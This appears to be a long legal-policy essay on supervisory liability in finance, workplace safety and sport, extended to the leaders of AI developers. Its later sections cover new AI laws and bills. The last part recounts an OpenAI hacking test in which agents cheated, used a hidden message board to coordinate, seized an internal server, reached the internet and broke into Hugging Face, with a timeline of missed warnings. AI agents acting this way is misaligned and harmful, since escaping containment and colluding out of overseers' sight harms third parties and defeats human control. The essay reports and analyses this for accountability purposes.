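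One objection is that leaders control less than they seem to. In *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, Park and Hahn (2024) used game theory to study a South Korean law that punishes executives for deaths at work. They found that harsher punishment does not guarantee fewer accidents, because the effect depends on how much control executives have over workers. For example, a factory owner can install machine guards, but workers in a hurry may remove them.

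This is a good reason to limit liability to people with real authority, but it doesn't refute the premise, which only compares leaders with outsiders. Outsiders have even less control over who removes a guard.

The premise also does not specify which leader should answer for a violation. A branch manager can check a broker's trades far more easily than the chief executive of a national chain can. The chief executive can easily make sure that branch managers carry out their checks and have the time and authority to do so. The premise therefore supports different duties at different levels, and gives little support for blaming a chief executive for a single bad trade that a working system missed.

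### Who really pays

Salomon Brothers paid $290 million over Paul Mozer's false bids, and its chief executive paid $100,000. Shareholders bore most of the firm's payment. A hired executive can also collect a bonus for a profitable year and leave before the firm is fined for that year's violations.

However, executives usually own shares in the firm, and the firm can punish them itself. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) counted nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 after which financial firms cut the bonus of someone responsible. But the regulator required firms to adjust bonuses in this way, so the figure is weak evidence that they would do so voluntarily.

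The premise is weakest for owners who run their own firms. Steven Cohen owned SAC Capital, so the $1.8 billion in penalties on his companies came largely out of his own wealth. A personal fine would have added little, but the bar on supervising restricted him in a way the corporate penalties had not.

Penalties on individuals may not reach them either, because somebody else may pay. There are two main ways to arrange this:

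- **Indemnification.** The company promises to reimburse its directors and officers for legal costs, and often for damages and settlements, that arise from their work. Delaware allows this if they acted in good faith. If the suit is on the company's behalf, however, it can generally cover only their legal costs, since otherwise it would be paying damages to itself.
- **Directors' and officers' insurance.** The company buys a policy that repays it for indemnifying its leaders. A part of the policy called Side A pays the leaders' losses directly when the company cannot, because it is bankrupt or the law forbids it. This kind of cover is how insurers can fund a settlement like the one over Boeing's crashes.

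Neither insurers nor employers cover everything. Insurance typically excludes criminal and regulatory penalties and deliberate misconduct, according to *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen, 2021). British financial firms are not allowed to pay or insure a fine that the FCA imposes on one of their managers. The SEC usually requires people who settle to promise not to claim a penalty back from anyone. Insurance therefore weakens shareholders' suits much more than it weakens regulators' fines, although it often pays for the lawyers in both. But an employer can quietly make up for a fine with a larger bonus later, which is hard to police.

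There are good reasons to allow some insurance. Without it, a director of modest means could lose his house defending against a claim that he eventually defeats, and people with valid claims might find that nobody can pay them.

### A deterrence sum

In the simplest model, a penalty deters if its size, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, exceeds the gain from misbehaving. Suppose a branch manager would gain $200,000 by leaving a high-earning broker alone, mostly through his share of the broker's commissions. The chance that a regulator catches and sanctions him is 10%. He earns $700,000 a year and could earn $200,000 in another industry, so a five-year industry bar would cost him $2.5 million in pay.

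| Sanction | Cost to the manager | Cost times 10% | Enough to outweigh $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $500,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 | No |
| The same fine, with 90% reimbursed | $50,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Five-year industry bar | $2.5 million | $250,000 | Yes, narrowly |

A fine would have to exceed $2 million to deter the supervisor, or $20 million if somebody reimbursed 90% of it. Barring him from the industry is more effective because he loses his income for years. A bar would deter a manager one year from retirement much less, because he would lose only $500,000.

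All of this depends on the chance of a sanction, which is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many violations go undiscovered. It may be far below 10%. Workplaces covered by the South Korean law had 179 serious accidents in its first ten months. The labour ministry referred 25 cases to prosecutors, who brought indictments in four, according to The Asia Business Daily. More indictments may have followed, but four in 179 is about 2%. At that rate, the penalty has to be 50 times the gain, or $10 million for the branch manager. In Britain, the FCA opened 34 investigations under the Senior Managers regime in nearly five years and completed one successful enforcement action, according to Sheen in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*.

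The sum leaves out harms like those to Theodore Urban, who won his case but lost his job and spent more than two years fighting. People also judge rare risks badly, and one famous case may frighten managers more than the odds justify. That effect may not last, though. The PRA found that managers became less nervous about the British regime as they got used to it. The PRA presents this as good news, but it could also mean that managers had noticed how few people were being punished.

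The standard of fault matters as well as the penalty. With the same penalty, strict liability can give a manager less reason to supervise than a negligence rule does. Suppose good supervision would cut the branch manager's chance of having a violation discovered under him from 10% to 4%. Under a negligence rule, a careful manager isn't liable, so supervising saves him the whole expected cost of the bar, $250,000. Under strict liability, he still faces the remaining 4% chance, an expected cost of $100,000. Supervising then saves him only $150,000, which is less than the $200,000 he gives up by doing it.

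This result assumes that regulators can tell careful managers from careless ones. If they often can't, strict liability looks better. But the result is still a problem for the NCAA's 2023 rule, under which a coach's good supervision can only reduce the penalty.

### When lawmakers reduced liability

The best evidence that liability changes behaviour comes from New England banks in the nineteenth century. States there passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so a banker who married after such a law had less to lose if his bank failed than one who married before it. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran compared the two groups' banks between 1867 and 1880.

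Banks borrowed more, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans when their managers had married after the law rather than before it. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest where the law had reduced bankers' liability most, as one would expect if liability was the cause. Bankers are also unlikely to have chosen when to marry based on how much risk they wanted their banks to take.

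These bankers stood to lose their own households' money when a bank did badly, whether or not anyone had broken a rule, but a supervisor faces a sanction only if a regulator finds a violation and decides to act. The study shows that personal exposure can make managers more careful, but it doesn't show that an occasional $50,000 fine would have the same effect.

In 2001 Nevada stopped holding directors and officers liable for breaches of duty unless they had committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting* (2021) explains that this became the default for every company incorporated there, without a shareholder vote. Researchers could therefore test the law's effects by comparing how Nevada companies and other companies changed after 2001, a method called difference-in-differences.

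*Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* (Donelson and Yust, 2014) found that Nevada companies lost value and performed worse after the state reduced the personal liability of officers and directors in 2001. They also had to correct more errors in their published accounts. That finding bears most directly on supervision, because a careful boss tends to catch honest errors. *How Director and Officer Liability Affects Corporate Tax Avoidance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reported that most measures of tax avoidance rose significantly among Nevada companies in 2001.

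Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?*, objects that Donelson and Yust used limited data and misunderstood the law's effect. He looked at the share prices of 106 Nevada companies around the time the law passed and found no loss. He argues that small companies, which Nevada mostly attracts, may save more on lawsuits than they lose through weaker discipline. This is a fair challenge to the finding about value, but a study of 106 mostly small companies could easily miss a moderate loss. His results also don't explain why errors in the accounts increased.

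Newer evidence mostly favours Donelson and Yust. In 2017 Nevada told its courts not to let other states' decisions override its own, more lenient law. *What Are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?* (Bennett, Stulz and Wang, 2026) estimates that this reduced the value of Nevada companies by more than 4%. The study compared the same companies in the two years before and after the change, so new arrivals in Nevada cannot explain the result. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the study, large companies lost nearly twice as much as small ones, which fits Eldar's view that the costs differ between companies.

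The 2017 law also weakened shareholders' rights more generally, so the 4% does not measure the effect of personal liability alone. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen point out that the 2001 law protected both directors and officers, so nobody can tell which group's behaviour mattered. Other states, including Texas, are nevertheless moving toward Nevada's approach, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Nevada v. Delaware* (2026).

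### When lawmakers increased it

Most of the Nevada research measures what shareholders gained or lost. South Korea's experience bears more directly on whether leaders prevent harm, because researchers there could count injuries and deaths. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) describes the law as intended to prevent serious accidents by punishing, among others, business owners and responsible managers who neglect their safety duties. After a fatal accident, they can face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea* (2024).

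The law took effect in January 2022, but at first only for businesses with at least 50 employees and for large construction projects. In the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, Park, Woo and Lee compared covered and uncovered businesses using national statistics for 2017 to 2023. They found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths. The rate of occupational disease in construction fell by an estimated 0.067, but the law may not be the cause, because diseases often take years to develop and this was one result among many.

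Two years is a short time in which to judge such a law. Small businesses also knew the law would cover them from 2024, and any that prepared early would have made it look less effective than it was. The study is still evidence against the idea that the threat of prison quickly makes workplaces safer.

Workplace deaths have fallen since then. *While total workplace deaths hit record low, manufacturing sector fatalities soar 79%* (Kim, 2026) reports 113 deaths in the first quarter of 2026, 24 fewer than a year earlier, despite the 79% rise in manufacturing. The government had also stepped up inspections (Financial News, 2026), and Bizhankook's *A Construction Worker Didn’t Come Home Again Today* points to a slump in construction, which leaves fewer people on building sites. Nobody has yet determined how much each of these factors contributed to the decline.

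The evidence on the British regime consists mostly of opinions. For its 2020 evaluation the PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. Among those that replied, 94% of senior managers and 96% of the staff who ran the regime said it had improved behaviour in the industry. But the managers were assessing themselves for a regulator that can fine them, and the PRA itself advised some caution in reading a regulator's survey of its own firms. This is a bigger problem than the size of the sample, which Reid notes in *A recent PRA report on SMCR provides feedback on the regime* was less than a tenth of the firms the PRA regulates.

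In a separate survey, the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, partly avoided this problem by asking employees about their leaders. The share who agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But banks were changing in many other ways during those years, and there was no comparison group.

Interviews give a similar picture. In *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, Hickman and Brener (2025) found that interviewees agreed record-keeping and accountability had improved, but disagreed about culture. Australia introduced a comparable regime for banks, and *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* combined a survey with 41 interviews in 15 organisations there. Executives said they felt more accountable and managed risks more diligently. Macquarie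 University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* also reports less groupthink in committees, because members knew that individuals would answer for decisions. These findings suggest how liability might work, but they don't show that banks broke fewer rules.

There appears to be no comparable study of suspended head coaches. Such a study would be difficult because the NCAA changed its rule for all its head coaches at once, leaving no similar group under the old rule to compare them with.

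Together, the studies support a limited form of the third premise. Leaders seem to become more careless when lawmakers remove a large and fairly certain personal risk, but there is much less evidence that adding a small or unlikely risk makes them more careful.

### Whether it is fair

Holding supervisors liable for failing to stop violations departs from the common-law view that people need not stop others from doing wrong. The usual justification is that supervisors accepted authority over other people and earn more for it, and that customers and colleagues rely on them to use it.

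But many supervisors have accepted less than this suggests. Fanto describes branch managers who lacked the standing to control the brokers under them, and compliance officers can become supervisors by trying to help. The premise applies to these people only if they had real power over the wrongdoer and could tell in advance that they would have to use it. The British statements of responsibilities give managers good notice of their duties, but they cannot give a weak manager authority over a star trader.

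Liability also depends partly on luck. Suppose two branch managers stop reading the exception reports. A broker under one of them cheats his customers, while the brokers under the other happen to be honest. The managers were equally careless, but under the SEC's rule only the first is liable. It seems unfair to treat them so differently when neither did anything to affect how the brokers behaved.

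The law accepts luck of this kind elsewhere. A drunk driver who kills someone goes to prison for much longer than one who gets home safely. The first branch manager also has no right to escape a deserved sanction just because the second one did. The CFTC's rule reduces the difference because it doesn't require an underlying violation, though the agency is less likely to notice a careless supervisor when nothing has gone wrong.

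Neither reply works when the supervisor was careful. Accepting a position of power is a reason to require care from supervisors, but not to punish those who were careful. Imprisoning supervisors who weren't at fault also raises the due-process objection that divided the judges in the DeCosters' case. The premise therefore supports sanctions for negligence much better than it supports strict liability.

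### Side effects

Middle managers sign the forms and send the emails, so regulators can often prove a case against them more easily than against top executives. At Ferris, Baker Watts, the deputy head of sales accepted a penalty while the chief executive faced no government action. A firm also has a reason to let someone it can replace take the blame.

Naming the top managers in advance should help, but it gives people a reason to look less important than they are. When the British regime began in 2016, some bankers avoided senior posts and others played down their influence, according to Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*. Regulators can counter this by checking who actually controls budgets, pay and hiring.

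Half the firms in the PRA's survey reported that the regime had made the industry more averse to risk. Some of this caution is intended, since British banks were not cautious enough before 2008. It becomes harmful when managers turn down useful, lawful business or spend their time protecting themselves. Some interviewees in *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) described managers who felt they had to "lawyer up".

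Critics in South Korea complain that companies produce paperwork to protect the boss instead of making work safer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss*. The newspaper also reports that a study by Kyunghyun Kim and Sungmin Seo found the law may discourage long-term investment, including spending on environmental and social goals. Regulators invite defensive paperwork when they judge supervision mainly by its records. They could instead check whether anyone acted on what the records showed.

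Personal liability may lead good candidates to refuse posts, and the clearest evidence of this comes from India. A 2013 law made independent directors, who sit on the board but do not run the company, personally liable for violations that they knew of and consented to, or that occurred when they had not acted diligently. It also banned companies from indemnifying them for corporate wrongdoing. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen studied companies on the National Stock Exchange from 2009 to 2016. The share of independent directors who left each year rose from 10.2% to 13.9%, while departures of inside directors, whom the law did not affect, did not rise significantly.

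Directors with valuable expertise were more likely to leave, and Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen estimated the resulting loss at 1.16% of a company's value. Directors with poor attendance also left more often, and those who stayed came to more meetings. The law therefore improved monitoring but drove away some of the people best able to do it. Subramanian (2012) found similarly mixed effects after a 2009 accounting scandal at the Indian company Satyam made directors more afraid of liability. India changed several other governance rules at about the same time as the law, but Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen tested the main ones and concluded that they did not explain the departures.

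Britain had much less trouble recruiting. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made any senior post hard to fill, and Hickman and Brener heard no support for reports that candidates were demanding "danger money". Pay and risk probably explain the difference. Indian law caps what independent directors can earn, and courts there have frozen directors' personal assets. Senior British bankers earn a great deal and have seen very few colleagues punished. If regulators imposed sanctions often enough to deter misconduct, recruitment might become harder in Britain too.

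Personal liability can discourage supervisors from looking for violations. A manager who asks questions and discovers a violation must either stop it, and perhaps lose money, or leave it alone and risk an email proving that he knew. If he never asks, he avoids that choice. The incentive not to ask is strongest under rules that require actual knowledge, but a negligence rule doesn't remove it entirely, because regulators still find it easier to prove a case against someone who received a warning.

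Strict liability, as under the NCAA's present rule, removes the legal advantage of ignorance. But a coach who finds a violation is expected to report it, which makes a penalty much more likely, so he may still prefer not to look if outsiders rarely discover violations. A rule can reduce this problem by requiring that certain information reach leaders whether or not they ask for it, and by treating them much more leniently when they find and report violations than when the violations come out some other way.

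## What the law now asks of the leaders of AI developers

The main laws written for AI developers impose duties and penalties on the company. None makes a chief executive personally liable because an employee or an AI agent broke a rule. Leaders can be held liable under older laws, mostly for misleading customers or investors. Delaware's oversight duty also covers the boards of several of the biggest developers.

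### Laws written for AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and how their internal governance ensures that staff carry out the framework. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. One of the causes the Act lists is a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

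Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer doesn't follow its own framework. The company pays the penalty, and the law doesn't require any officer to sign the framework.

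One provision of SB 53 addresses leaders who would rather not know about problems. Large developers must let certain employees report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an engineer reports that her team has been skipping a test that the framework requires, the directors should have the report within three months. SB 53 does not penalize them for ignoring it, but a shareholder who later sues them has a record of what they knew.

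New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The developer again pays the penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act has much larger fines. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary code of practice, under which they commit to define who is responsible for managing these risks at each level of the company, including the board. This resembles a British responsibilities map, but the Commission cannot fine the individuals named as responsible.

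### Older laws that reach individuals

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Courts let it obtain an order against an individual who took part in a company's deceptive practice or had authority to control it. To make that person pay, the agency generally must also show that they knew of the deception, were recklessly indifferent to the truth, or deliberately avoided learning it. Since 2021, when the Supreme Court narrowed the FTC's power to recover money, the more likely result has been an order restricting the person's future conduct.

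The FTC has used this power in a case that looks a lot like failure to supervise. Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, exposed the data of about 2.5 million customers in 2020. The FTC named its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, partly because he had hired senior executives for other jobs but nobody to run security. He settled, and the 2023 order requires him to make sure that any other company he runs has a security programme if it collects data on enough people. Christine Wilson, one of the commissioners, objected that the agency was replacing a chief executive's judgment about priorities with its own.

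Her objection would be weaker in a case against the head of an AI developer who had publicly promised particular safeguards. If a company tells customers that it tests every agent in a sealed environment, and its chief executive knows that staff have stopped doing so, he knows about the deception and could control it. The FTC would have a harder case if the company had promised nothing and an agent broke into a stranger's computer, because it would have to argue that the break-in was an unfair practice.

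Securities law works in much the same way but protects investors. An executive who knowingly or recklessly misleads them about safety commits fraud, and anyone who controls the company may have to prove good faith under section 20(a). The SEC brought such a case in 2023 against SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to get into its customers' systems, and its head of security, Timothy Brown. A judge dismissed most of the case but allowed a claim about a security statement on the company's website to go ahead. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before trial.

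A stricter rule applies when a company first sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue every director and every officer who signed the registration statement if it contains a material falsehood. These directors and officers can avoid liability only by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. Anthropic has prepared a registration statement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a Reuters report that the prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of greater potential for harm from its models' autonomous capabilities.

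Section 11 may be the closest current law comes to requiring AI leaders to check what their staff are doing, since a director who asked no questions will struggle to show a reasonable investigation. But it covers only what the company tells investors, and only investors can recover damages. A developer could describe a dangerous practice accurately in its prospectus and continue it without being liable under Section 11.

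### The oversight duty and AI boards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, are Delaware companies, and Meta's leaders faced their privacy suit in Delaware. xAI belongs to SpaceX, a Texas company, and Texas law makes such suits against directors even harder to win.

For OpenAI and Anthropic, safety is very probably "mission critical" as Delaware's Supreme Court used the phrase in the Blue Bell case. Each company depends on one family of products, as Blue Bell depended on ice cream, and could lose its customers and its freedom to operate after a disaster. Anthropic's prospectus would help a shareholder argue this. The argument is harder to make about Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, though a judge treated aircraft safety as mission critical at Boeing despite that company's size.

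The oversight duty is mainly about obeying the law, and until recently a developer could release a poorly tested model without breaking any rule about testing. SB 53 matters beyond its $1 million penalty because a large developer that ignores its published framework now violates state law, rather than merely making a bad business decision. Directors who knew that managers were ignoring the framework and did nothing would be much closer to bad faith.

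OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This protects directors who delay a profitable model for safety, but it gives almost no legal protection to people harmed by an unsafe model, because directors owe them no duty they can enforce. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. Directors who made an informed decision with no personal stake in it will normally win.

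OpenAI has accepted more than the statute requires. When it reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee can also stop a model's release. A shareholder would therefore find it hard to claim that OpenAI's board has no system for overseeing safety, and would instead have to show that directors saw a serious warning and consciously ignored it.

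That could be difficult even when the facts look bad. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Duball, the *New York Times* later reported, partly from company emails, that staff security concerns had gone unheeded months earlier. A warning emailed to a manager is not a warning to the board, and since 2025 shareholders inspecting a Delaware company's records mostly cannot get emails. If the report is right, it matters more for officers, who must act on red flags in their own area and report serious ones to their superiors.

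### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, the heads of AI companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to:

- adopt internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models;
- give the staff who oversee those controls enough power to stop models from hacking other systems;
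- have outsiders assess the company;
- have an independent committee at board level review internal reports on how the controls are working.

The government announced no penalty for breaking any part of the agreement. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported that day in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other".

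The board committee could still have legal effects. The suit against Blue Bell's directors was allowed to proceed because their board had no committee on food safety and received no regular reports about it. An AI developer that signed the commitment but never formed the committee would be in a worse position than Blue Bell, because its chief executive had publicly accepted that it needed one. If the committee exists, shareholders can still inspect its papers and minutes, because they are formal board materials. If these included a report that agents keep escaping their test environments, followed by minutes that record no response, shareholders would have the kind of evidence that oversight suits usually lack.

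Boeing's directors, on the other hand, won their second case largely because their new safety committee had received many reports and managers were working on the problems. A developer's board that reads its auditor's findings and approves a plan for each would probably win too, even if the plans worked badly. So the commitment mainly creates a risk of liability for directors who publicize it and then ignore it. It could also support a claim for deception if a company tells customers or investors that it is keeping promises it has dropped.

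The administration took a harsher tone ten days later, on 9 October. After Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and fix the harm. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force did not specify the consequences for companies that fail to comply.

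It is not clear which law the task force had in mind. Nine days earlier, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had told senators that no existing law requires AI companies to report that someone has hacked or exploited their frontier models, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). His claim is a little too broad, because SB 53 requires reports of some incidents. But several of the law's incident categories apply only if somebody dies or is injured, so a developer could suffer or cause a serious break-in without having to tell California. The task force's statement doesn't fill that gap, because a task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one. At most, the statement puts boards on notice of what the government expects.

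### Why hacking law does not fit

On 30 September, Ohm testified at a Senate hearing on attacks by "rogue" AI agents. He asked senators to take any of the long reports on the Hugging Face break-in and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him telling them that the result "would read like a criminal indictment", complete with a confession.

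The obstacle is that no employee did those things. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without permission. Under the Justice Department's charging policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have asked the agents to attack anyone. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that hacking law in general assumes that a human intended the break-in. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told CyberScoop that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

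Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, disagrees. He thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly claim surprise. After a second, third or fourth, he argues, developers know what their agents can do, so the next attack is "at a minimum knowing". This is a good argument that the next developer would be reckless or negligent. It is less convincing under the present Act, because a developer can know that agents sometimes break into computers without intending them to enter a particular one. It would be much stronger against a manager who learned that a break-in was under way and let it continue.

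The gap matters for supervisors because most of the rules in securities law and sport depend on an underlying violation. If no one has committed a crime when an agent breaks in, there is no crime that the chief executive of its developer can be held responsible for failing to prevent.

Civil law offers more ways to hold developers liable. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Ohm pointed to state claims for negligence and defective products, and to the ban on unfair and deceptive practices. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for cases in which agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He suggested letting victims of an agent's cyberattack sue developers and deployers under the federal hacking law, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.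 In all of these cases, the company would normally pay, not its executives.

A lawsuit filed the day before the hearing is already testing part of this. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants an injunction to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, not damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Since January 2026, a California law has barred AI developers from defending a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That helps the group, but the group must still prove every part of its claim, and California's computer-access law also generally requires knowing access.

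### Bills in Congress

Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was unsettled whether developers are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm.

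Members of Congress have proposed several ways to settle it, none of which appears to have become law.

| Proposal | Main effect | Whom it reaches | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Hawley and Durbin) | Treats AI systems as products, so that injured people can bring product-liability claims | Companies | Introduced in 2025 |
| RISE Act (Lummis) | Shields developers from some civil claims | Reduces developers' liability | Introduced in June 2025 |
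| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Requires developers to be able to shut their models down | Companies | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Superintelligence ban (Sanders) | Forbids labs to develop superintelligence | Depends on its penalties | Reported as planned in September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Extends hacking law to the operators and developers of agents | Companies, and perhaps executives | Announced in late September 2026 |
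| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers | Developers | Draft published in October 2026 |

Most of these proposals would change the liability of companies but not of their leaders. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, describes the AI LEAD Act as holding "AI companies accountable". Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* on 7 October that Representative Lori Trahan's draft has a similar aim for people harmed by a developer's agents. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a broader framework on "catastrophic" AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

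Two House members proposed the kill switch bill days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a developer to take emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Fines could reach $20 million a day, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, also from Lieu's office. At that rate, one hour of fines would probably exceed what two days of the developer's worst conduct would cost its chief executive personally, unless the board cut his pay or dismissed him.

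Senator Bernie Sanders's reported plan goes furthest. It would ban labs from developing superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Prosecutors could easily attribute a violation of the ban to a company's leaders, because a company can hardly train its most advanced model without their approval. Leaders who approved the training would be taking part in the offence, so prosecutors would have little need for a rule about supervision.

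Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from civil suits over errors by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers publish specified information about their models. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Because the Act concerns claims by clients and patients, it would do little to protect anyone from a case like Hugging Face's.

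The Hawley–Murphy bill is the one most likely to put an executive in the dock. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described it as forthcoming when the hearing took place. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the two senators had introduced it, though LaCasse still wrote of plans a day later. By 葉's account, it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to create two new kinds of criminal and civil liability:

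- An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

Under the reported terms, a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable, however much damage its agent did. That is milder than Hawley's summary of his approach at the hearing, "if you break it, you pay for it", which sounds like strict liability. The terms are still severe for a criminal law, because "should have known" is a negligence standard. They would also remove the obstacle that Ohm described, since prosecutors could charge a developer without showing that anyone intended the break-in.

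The developer's offence is close to failure to supervise, with the AI agent in place of the careless broker. Whether it covers a chief executive depends on who counts as a "developer". Senator Chris Murphy has said that executives could face jail if their products cause damage. If the word means only the company, executives would not automatically face jail, because a company cannot go to prison and the courts developed the responsible corporate officer doctrine for public-welfare offences, not for hacking. Prosecutors would then have to show that the executive took part in or helped with the company's offence, for example by ordering staff to remove a safeguard.

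## Whether an AI agent can be a subordinate

Most supervision rules are written for a subordinate who is a person. The Securities Exchange Act, for example, refers to "another person" who commits a violation, and it defines a person as a human being, a company or a government body. An AI agent is none of these. If an agent at a brokerage churned customers' accounts without anyone telling it to, the branch manager could argue that nobody under him had done anything wrong.

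Congress could fix that with a new definition, but intent is a harder problem. Securities fraud and hacking both depend on the offender's state of mind, and courts have no settled way to decide whether software knows or intends anything.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, so the possible answers can now be tested on real cases.

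### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran this test on its own systems. It wanted to know how well several models could break into software, so it left off many of the safeguards in its public products. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. When they got stuck, some looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages and got online through an internal server that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers.

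OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it describe several earlier warnings:

- Late May: An internal team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test and find the message board. The on-call staff advise that the test need not stop.
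- 5 July: After the server fails, staff discover that agents had taken administrator control of it. They take it offline and start to rebuild it. The leaders handling the incident do not realise that the message board exists.
- 7 July: The tests resume. By the next day agents are online again.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces a security incident. OpenAI contacts it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.
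- 19 and 20 July: Another alert leads OpenAI to its agents' part in the break-in. It tells Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st.

A supervision case would probably depend on the decision of 27 June, when staff let the test continue after finding agents using an unauthorised channel and a route into the rest of the network. A wider search then might have found more, just as checking the paperwork for one auction would have revealed Mozer's second false bid. In May, agents in an unrelated project had already used Hugging Face logins that strangers had left exposed online.

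It is less clear which leader was at fault. What the staff learned in May and June apparently did not reach the leaders in charge on 5 July. That would help them under a rule that requires actual knowledge, but under a negligence rule somebody would have to explain why the information had not reached them.

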